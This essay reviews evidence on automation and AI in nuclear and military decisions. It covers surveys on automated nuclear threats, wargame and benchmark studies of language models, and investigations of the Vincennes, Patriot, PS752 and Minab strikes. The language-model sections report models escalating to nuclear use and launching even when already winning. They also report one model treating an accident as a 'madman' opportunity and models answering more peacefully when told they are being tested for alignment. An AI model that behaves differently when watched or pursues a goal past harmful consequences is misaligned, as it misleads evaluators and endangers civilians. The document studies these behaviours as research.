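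In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

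The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public and told those who read the automated version that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and omitted that sentence and its counterpart about Putin, because a real system might let a person override the machine. The third, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 members of parliament. Each member of the public read one of the two versions, but the MPs read both, in random order.

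The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| Study | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, stronger wording | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% "strongly opposed" crossing, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| Public, weaker wording | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
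| MPs, weaker wording | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Support 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first study found both effects. The second also found that automated threats were more credible, but its estimate for backing down, though in the same direction, was too imprecise to rule out chance. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely.

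Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented device would give them a better excuse with voters. A simpler possibility is that the result is partly luck. In a sample of 117, nine points is a net change of about ten or eleven people, and this was the only one of the three comparisons among MPs to reach statistical significance.

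Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier account of the same experiments, also reports responses to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 54 percent of the public would have used missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia after the vague warning, compared with 45 percent after an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not the threat was automated. Among MPs, making the threat explicit accounted for about two-thirds of the total shift towards backing down, and automation for about one-third.

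### Does the extra danger deter?

These studies are the most direct evidence available that a more dangerous arrangement can give a state more coercive power. This is concerning because Russia was the aggressor in the scenario.

But the public's fear of accidents makes the result harder to interpret. In Schelling's theory, a threat gives its target a reason to hold back only if crossing the line raises the risk of war. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the perceived chance of an accidental strike by about 13 points if NATO did not. If respondents had only compared these two risks, automation would have given them almost no extra reason to back down.

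Some respondents may have reacted to the general sense of danger. Others may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO gave way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down, but backing down makes sense only if it ends the danger.

Respondents in the scenario also knew for certain that the automated system was on, which removed one of the coercer's hardest problems. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real rival's doubts about this could weaken the threat, and they leave the effect to future research.

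The results do not apply directly to AI decision support because the studies did not test a threat by a leader who relied on AI advice but kept the final decision.

### From survey answers to government decisions

Respondents to the Estonia survey risked nothing and faced no incoming missiles. The aircraft experiments did impose time limits, but mistakes had no consequences. The experiments cannot show whether real fear would make leaders more cautious than the surveys suggest or make them rush.

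MPs are closer to power than ordinary voters, but most would have no say in a nuclear crisis. They answered alone, whereas a prime minister would hear from military chiefs, intelligence agencies and allies. Britain would also have to weigh its promise to defend Estonia and the damage to NATO of breaking it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public nearly always responded in the same direction. That supports using public surveys as a rough guide to elite responses, but the MPs in their own study differed from the public on whether automation made the threat credible.

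Politicians' public statements may be no better a guide, because leaders have good reason to say that threats won't deter them whether or not the threats are working. Weeks after the MP survey, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russia's "irresponsible" nuclear rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine.

Another limitation is that the surveys asked only the targets of a threat how they would respond. They did not ask Russian leaders whether they would give up control of a nuclear launch to gain a few points of credibility, and leaders who value their own authority might refuse. However, the MPs did not consider the automated system significantly more prone to accidents, and Schwartz and Horowitz infer that leaders may be slightly less reluctant to adopt such systems than some analysts expect.

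## Simulated crises with language models

While those experiments tested people who receive machine advice, other researchers have asked large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) what a government should do in a crisis. The practical concern is that such models could influence the list of options staff put before a leader, more than the launch order itself. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements into a model and asks it to suggest deterrent options.

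A user's request to a model for advice contains a goal, such as to deter, to win or to avoid war. The wording hardly matters if the model gives much the same advice for each goal, but if the advice changes sharply, whoever writes the instructions has a large and mostly invisible influence on what the leader sees.

### The wargames of 2024

Much later work builds on a simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which Elbaum and Panter describe in detail. In each run, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, starting from calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over a whole game. A few runs ended in nuclear use, with no predictable pattern. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base. It was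 the only one that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers, a step companies use partly to discourage harmful replies.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models and national-security experts respond to the same simulated US–China crisis. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models in 2025. But two larger studies from 2026 found such big differences between models and set-ups that "language models escalate" is no longer an adequate summary.

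### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The escalation ladder had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only their descriptions. A single tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450.

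| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's 14 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of games. That figure may slightly overstate nuclear use, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, and a model that jumped straight to one would be counted without having fired anything. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war (1,000), and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents raised the lesser action it had chosen.

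No model picked any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) to 900. Claude's escalation hardly changed with deadlines, but its record fell from six wins in six games to two in six.

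The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The open-ended games concerned alliances and global standing. In one deadline scenario, the model was told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and in another it was warned of the government's violent overthrow. The most useful case is a race for mineral deposits, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons there, after being told that the side with more territory on turn 15 would take everything. On the last turn, it reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

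This kind of deadline left the models with fewer turns to recover, but it did not shorten the time they had to think on each turn. Their position was closer to that of a government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits than to that of one that must decide quickly after a missile warning.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had crossed the tactical threshold. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but mutual destruction ended a game only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. The models saw the results of each turn, so they could learn that escalation was rewarded. Payne's conclusion that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models is therefore partly a result of the rules he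 wrote, but the rules cannot easily explain why the three models behaved so differently.

The accident rule is the part of the simulation most relevant to accidental escalation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving it one to three rungs higher. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games, and only the side that had one knew it was an accident. A leader who wanted to avoid war would have a strong reason to tell the other side, and the models could do so in public statements. Some looked for an advantage instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably.

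### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Long games show how a crisis might develop, but they make it hard to tell what caused any one decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses single questions instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation in a crisis. The rest are divided equally among arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

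In one escalation scenario, China's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, much like the dangerous conventional attacks Posen described. The model, acting as an adviser, must choose one of five recommendations: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, for about 380,000 responses.

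The scenarios have no right answers. The main measure is the share of responses that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with every scenario weighted equally. The table covers the escalation scenarios.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
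| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

Unlike the models in Payne's games, these models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. They recommended threatening to use them much more often than using them. A model's restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Gemini was the most likely to avoid escalation altogether, but it declined to cooperate on arms control 69 percent of the time.

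The share of nuclear recommendations also varied by country, averaging 31 percent across models for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use. But an analyst who asked a model what North Korea might do next could get a more alarming answer than the same facts would produce for another country, and would have no way of knowing whether the difference was justified.

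Disagreement between identical runs is a more basic problem for anyone seeking advice. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a given question, a staff officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Someone who already favours a threat could therefore easily find support for it.

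Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. The researchers set it to 1. Lowering it would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily wiser. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Changing the goal

Jensen and colleagues did not give the models a goal, but they tested the effect of pressure by adding to some prompts that the situation threatened the state's survival and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

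In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) kept one goal fixed and varied how much a nuclear strike would help achieve it. Nine models advised a fictional country on the last move of a contest over a resource. The prompt told them their leadership expected them to "WIN". Only their country had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Across versions of the scenario, the country was either losing badly, level with its rival, or so far ahead that it would win without launching.

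Claude Opus 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 90 percent of the English runs in which its side was losing and in none of the others. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time in English, even in runs they were already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of those runs and explained in one of them that a launch "eliminates all residual risk". The prompt set no penalty for launching and did not mention civilians. The models that launched while winning kept optimising for their stated goal after it was secure, although a real government would always have to weigh harmful consequences.

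Elbaum and Panter came closest to changing the goal itself. They repeated the version of the 2024 wargame that starts calm, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variation ten times.

| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Fifty words of advice on escalation | – | 8% |
| Think about balancing objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
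| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country per game to zero. Over ten games with eight countries each, the total fell from about six to zero.

The result shows that a sentence or two can greatly change a model's behaviour, but not that the new behaviour is better overall. The researchers measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their other objectives. A model that never escalates would score perfectly even if its rivals took advantage of it, as GPT-5.2's rivals did in Payne's open-ended games. A sentence or two asking for victory would presumably make a model escalate more.

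GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised real countries, with no stated goal | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Led a country against a nuclear rival | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, facing a final defeat | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
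| Touchent | Told to win against an enemy unable to retaliate | Launched in every English run |

The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of this range comes from the goal each model was given. They show that no single test can establish whether a model is cautious. No published experiment appears to have put one model through the same crisis under separate instructions to win, to deter and to avoid war, and measured both how far it escalated and whether its rival held back. Anyone proposing to optimise such a system for deterrence would need the results of such an experiment.

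### One sentence, or another language

Prompt changes that don't give the model a new goal can matter just as much. Touchent mainly wanted to test the effect of language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs but only 17 percent of Japanese ones. When it was already winning, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When the instruction was to write in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent, even though the rest of the prompt was still in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. The models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese.

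In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale conventional or unspecified war to change another government's policy. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 27 to almost zero.

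The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. Without it, the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths were the most important for 12. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, while the weight on civilian deaths hardly changed.

The models may have reacted to the word "tested", in which case a safety test could make them look more peaceful than they would be in a headquarters. Or they may have taken "human values" as an instruction, which would be another example of behaviour following the goal. Chupilkin notes that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual words.

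### The dispute over what it means

One can worry about these results without assuming that a model will control a weapon. Jensen and colleagues argue that software that readily offers nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. Payne thinks the models drew the crucial line at all-out war, whereas governments since 1945 have drawn it at any nuclear use. An adviser that draws the line at all-out war could shift a discussion just by listing a tactical nuclear strike as one of several options, even if it recommended nothing extreme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that there is no way to verify that a model's decisions will not escalate a conflict catastrophically.

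Elbaum and Panter reply that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. They argue that the alarming results come from models that researchers used without careful prompts or settings, and that officials will adopt the technology anyway. Nobody has announced plans to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will make that decision.

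Sceptics can also object that the tests are artificial. Touchent presented the launch as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals might be more relevant than the moves made in the game. In the benchmark, four of the five options involved a threat or use of force. When the researchers let models reject the whole list in a small follow-up, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Most of their alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

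Models may also be more restrained about real wars than invented ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the Iran war after damage to the Natanz nuclear site in March 2026. The models tended to rate a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as plausible. But these were forecasts, and a model that correctly predicts restraint in others might still not recommend it.

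The hardest objection to answer is that Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all tested models without giving people the same task. Payne describes the 2024 comparison with experts as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive". Touchent quotes a weaker line from that study, which says that responses "can be more aggressive". That study's exercise also had no nuclear options. Human players might also escalate quickly in a game that rewarded escalation with territory.

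There is therefore strong evidence that the advice depends on the model, the wording and chance, but only weak evidence that models generally tend to escalate. This variability is enough to cause trouble in a crisis, and careful prompting only partly solves the problem. Elbaum and Panter's own results show how much influence the person writing a prompt has over the advice, and a commitment to human control over launches does not cover who writes the prompts or which of five different answers reaches the leader.

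### Simulations as a tool for planners

The same models may be more useful for exploring crises than for giving advice during one. Payne argues that they can help planners test alliances and deterrence arrangements by playing thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be far too expensive with human players.

One of Payne's games followed the kind of path a planner might look for. With one turn left before a deadline, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Even without knowing how often this would happen, a planner can learn from it that a rival's early restraint may not reliably predict what it will do when it faces defeat.

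Estimating how often such a path would occur is much harder. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one of 14 games, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 34 percent, even if all the games are treated as alike. More games would narrow that range, but the estimate would still apply only to Gemini under Payne's rules.

Simulated leaders are also a poor test of strategic theory. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas in how the models reasoned about commitment and reputation, but they were trained on a large amount of strategic writing, so they may be repeating the theory. He accepts that simulations are useful only if researchers first calibrate them against how people behave. As a practical first step, Jensen and colleagues propose putting their scenarios to human experts and comparing both the answers and how often the experts agree.

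## Automated and AI-assisted systems in conventional war

Unlike survey respondents and language models, military operators make decisions with lives at stake. Some of their worst mistakes led to official investigations that compared what sensors detected with what crews believed. Of the four cases below, only the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved AI in today's sense of the term.

| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Patriot losses, 2003 | Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Minab school, 2026 |
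|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Older automation | Older automation | Missile unit with a human operator | AI-assisted targeting |
| Sensor data or intelligence | Accurate | Friend-or-foe signals unreliable | Direction wrong by 107 degrees | Out of date |
| Software's classification | None | Enemy missile | None reported | Not public |
| Operators' reading | Fighter descending to attack | Trusted the software | Threat heading for Tehran | Naval base |
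| Alert level | In a gun battle, warned of attacks | Wartime missile defence | Raised two hours earlier | First day of a war |
| Time available | 7 minutes, under 1 for the final decision | Under 10 seconds in one case | Under 4 minutes | Not public |
| Main error | Human | Software and human | Human | Old intelligence; AI's part unknown |

### Accurate data on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the plane accurately. The system's recordings show the plane climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew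 told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

Aegis did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to. One console briefly picked up a military identification signal, probably from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. The operator had aimed the console's query at the airfield, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. One officer suggested the plane might be civilian, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

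Investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress reject information that contradicts what they expect. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, describes a software problem that could explain one false report. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the crewman who kept reporting a descent would have seen a steady climb on his own display.

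The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain relied on what he heard. His air-defence adviser could have checked the console in front of him but did not. Crist thought the adviser's last report, that the plane was descending rapidly, "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings.

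The alert level had already shaped how the crew would interpret an unknown aircraft. Task-force directives told ships to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to link the plane to the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, a presumption under which the airliner's silence counted against it.

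A less advanced American ship nearby, USS Sides, tracked the same plane. Its captain noticed that it was climbing, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He correctly concluded that it was an airliner, but he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its better equipment gave it a better picture.

### Patriot's mistaken classifications

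In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, misclassified two friendly aircraft. It classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot crews shot down both planes, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war. Nine were against enemy missiles and two (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft.

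The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Patriot therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. Nearly one engagement in five was still a mistake because there were so few enemy missiles, an example of the base-rate problem in detection theory.

The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since no missile it engaged caused damage or deaths. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, with a largely automatic firing procedure, and its operators were trained to trust the software. But in Iraq, it faced only a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

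Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but Hawley found that operator training did not cover this problem. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot's operators also had little independent information. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that a failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment contributed to the loss. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had appeared to the plane's crew to be working. The Defense Science Board adds that the American identification system had already performed badly in exercises, and that weak data links could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". An operator who formally controlled the weapon might therefore have had no practical way to check how it had classified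 a target.

Combat experience did not quickly solve the problem. The Army tested a revised version of the software, but Hawley writes that mistaken engagements and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software mostly left out the human-performance problems. Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance, so the hardware and software could look successful even if crews could not use them safely.

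### The operator who fired without an answer

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had raised its alert level about two hours earlier, during a confrontation with the United States, according to World of Aviation.

AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) summarises Iran's initial findings. The crew had not realigned the radar after the unit's recent move, and the resulting 107-degree error in direction made an airliner leaving Tehran's airport look like a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards the city. The operator classified it as a threat, tried to reach a coordination centre and fired without getting a reply, which broke Iranian procedure. The plane had begun its take-off roll less than four minutes earlier, going by the times in FlightGlobal's account.

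Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so it had a reason to focus on one operator. A Canadian forensic team's *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* argues that his commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. Its chapter on command and control failures adds that a military coordination centre had civilian radar data and the flight's details, but Iran did not show whether anyone sent them to the missile unit.

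The rule requiring confirmation was a sound safeguard and would have prevented the shooting if the operator had followed it. But he was able to fire alone, so no technical barrier kept him from breaking it.

### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure. The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Most of what is known therefore comes from anonymous officials.

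American forces used AI widely in the campaign. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and supports decisions about strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the system identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

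No published finding establishes whether AI selected the school. Air Force Times reports that the building stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators considered whether AI or other data tools were to blame. People familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) that humans were to blame, not AI, but O'Connor cites media reports that included over-reliance on AI among the causes.

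Two later reports describe warnings that could have prevented the strike. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated prompts in the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because military systems did not share data.

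If these accounts are accurate, people disregarded a useful machine warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. AI could still have contributed indirectly, because a tool that produces targets faster gives reviewers more warnings to handle in the same time. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab.

### Counting targets

Most of the figures that officials and reporters give for AI-assisted targeting concern volume and speed. According to O'Connor, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and 13,000 in the first month. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.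 No error rate for the campaign appears to have been published with these figures.

Without a measure of decision quality, it is hard to tell whether speed came from better software or less checking. Suppose a headquarters approves 1,000 targets a day and always has 20 reviewers on duty. Each target gets about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time. If the headquarters cuts the reviewers to ten and still approves 1,000 targets, its output per person doubles, but each target gets only about 14 minutes. Skipping a check also shortens the time from detection to strike. Targets per day, staff replaced and time to strike can therefore all improve while the decisions get worse, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

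A percentage alone could also be misleading. If 99 percent of 13,000 targets were correct, 130 would still be wrong. An error rate would be useful only if it separated harmless mistakes from strikes on places such as schools. To calculate such a rate, forces would have to investigate what they hit.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI has also been short of staff. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, the month the war began, according to a congressional watchdog's findings described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio,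 2026).

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. A campaign can therefore hit most of its targets without achieving its political aim, although Maven's choice of targets may not be the reason, since many things affect the outcome of a war. Similarly, a nuclear warning system judged by the seconds it saves could score well without serving its purpose.

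### How well the comparison fits nuclear command

Conventional systems face many real targets, so armed forces can compare what the software reported with what was there. Nuclear warning crews have no real attacks against which to check their systems, and a government could not count on correcting its software after a mistaken nuclear war. In principle, this makes conventional AI much easier to correct. Patriot's history suggests the advantage may be smaller in practice, because the Army had evidence of misclassification before the war and still had trouble with it afterwards.

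Patriot is also closer to nuclear warning than Maven is, in that nearly everything it tracked in Iraq was harmless. But its error rate would be intolerable in nuclear command. At the American rate of about 6,500 potential missile events a month, one mistaken launch per 20,500 events would mean about four accidental nuclear wars a year. Software that performs well in air defence would therefore need many further checks before anyone could rely on it for nuclear decisions.

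Nuclear command has more checks than conventional forces do. A ship's captain or a missile operator may detect, judge and fire within a few minutes from one place. An American nuclear warning goes through several command posts, so in June 1980 NORAD could tell the others that their screens were wrong. The people who fired in 1988, 2003 and 2020 had no comparable check that worked in time. One mistake is therefore probably less likely to lead to a nuclear launch than the conventional cases suggest.

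These conventional cases are better evidence of how several checks can fail together. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. A nuclear warning conference could have the same weakness if every participant relied on one AI assessment.

Another difference is the risk of waiting. The captain of the Vincennes believed that he could lose his ship within a minute, whereas a government with well-hidden submarines can wait and still retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons and plans to launch on warning is closer to the captain's position. Its leaders, like him, might treat an unexplained signal as hostile because they expect an attack and think they have no time to find out more.

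## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Safeguards for AI in nuclear warning have to work when a frightened person has only minutes to act. In a similar situation in 2020, an Iranian operator who had orders to wait for confirmation was still able to fire without it, and he shot down an airliner. No government has published a trial of any of these safeguards in nuclear command, so the evidence comes mostly from past false alarms, conventional weapons, experiments and arithmetic.

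### Raw data and a channel without AI

The simplest proposal is to show officers the direct sensor readings beside any AI assessment, and to keep one warning channel that uses no machine learning. This guards against software that misreads good data or corrupts it on the way to a screen. The best evidence is the false alarm of June 1980, when officers could see from the direct feeds that no sensor had detected a launch.

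A channel without AI could not handle all the data from new satellites, but it could perform a narrower check, such as whether many bright missiles are rising from known launch areas. Hand-written rules may be enough for that, though they would be poor at detecting a faint or unusual weapon.

Even a crude second channel can be valuable. Suppose an AI alarm in a crisis has a 50 percent chance of being right. The second channel detects 95 percent of large attacks, gives a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless events, and makes its errors independently of the AI. The probability of an attack then rises to 99 percent if the second channel also reports one, and falls to 5 percent if it doesn't.

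How much this safeguard weakens deterrence depends on what leaders may do when the channels disagree. If they may launch on warning only when both channels report an attack, an enemy that can hide its attack from the plain channel could delay retaliation. A state whose forces can survive an attack loses little by waiting. Planners who rely on launch on warning would lose part of that option, so they are the most likely to object. The plain channel also needs crews who still practise reading raw data after software has taken over the routine work.

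### Separate models

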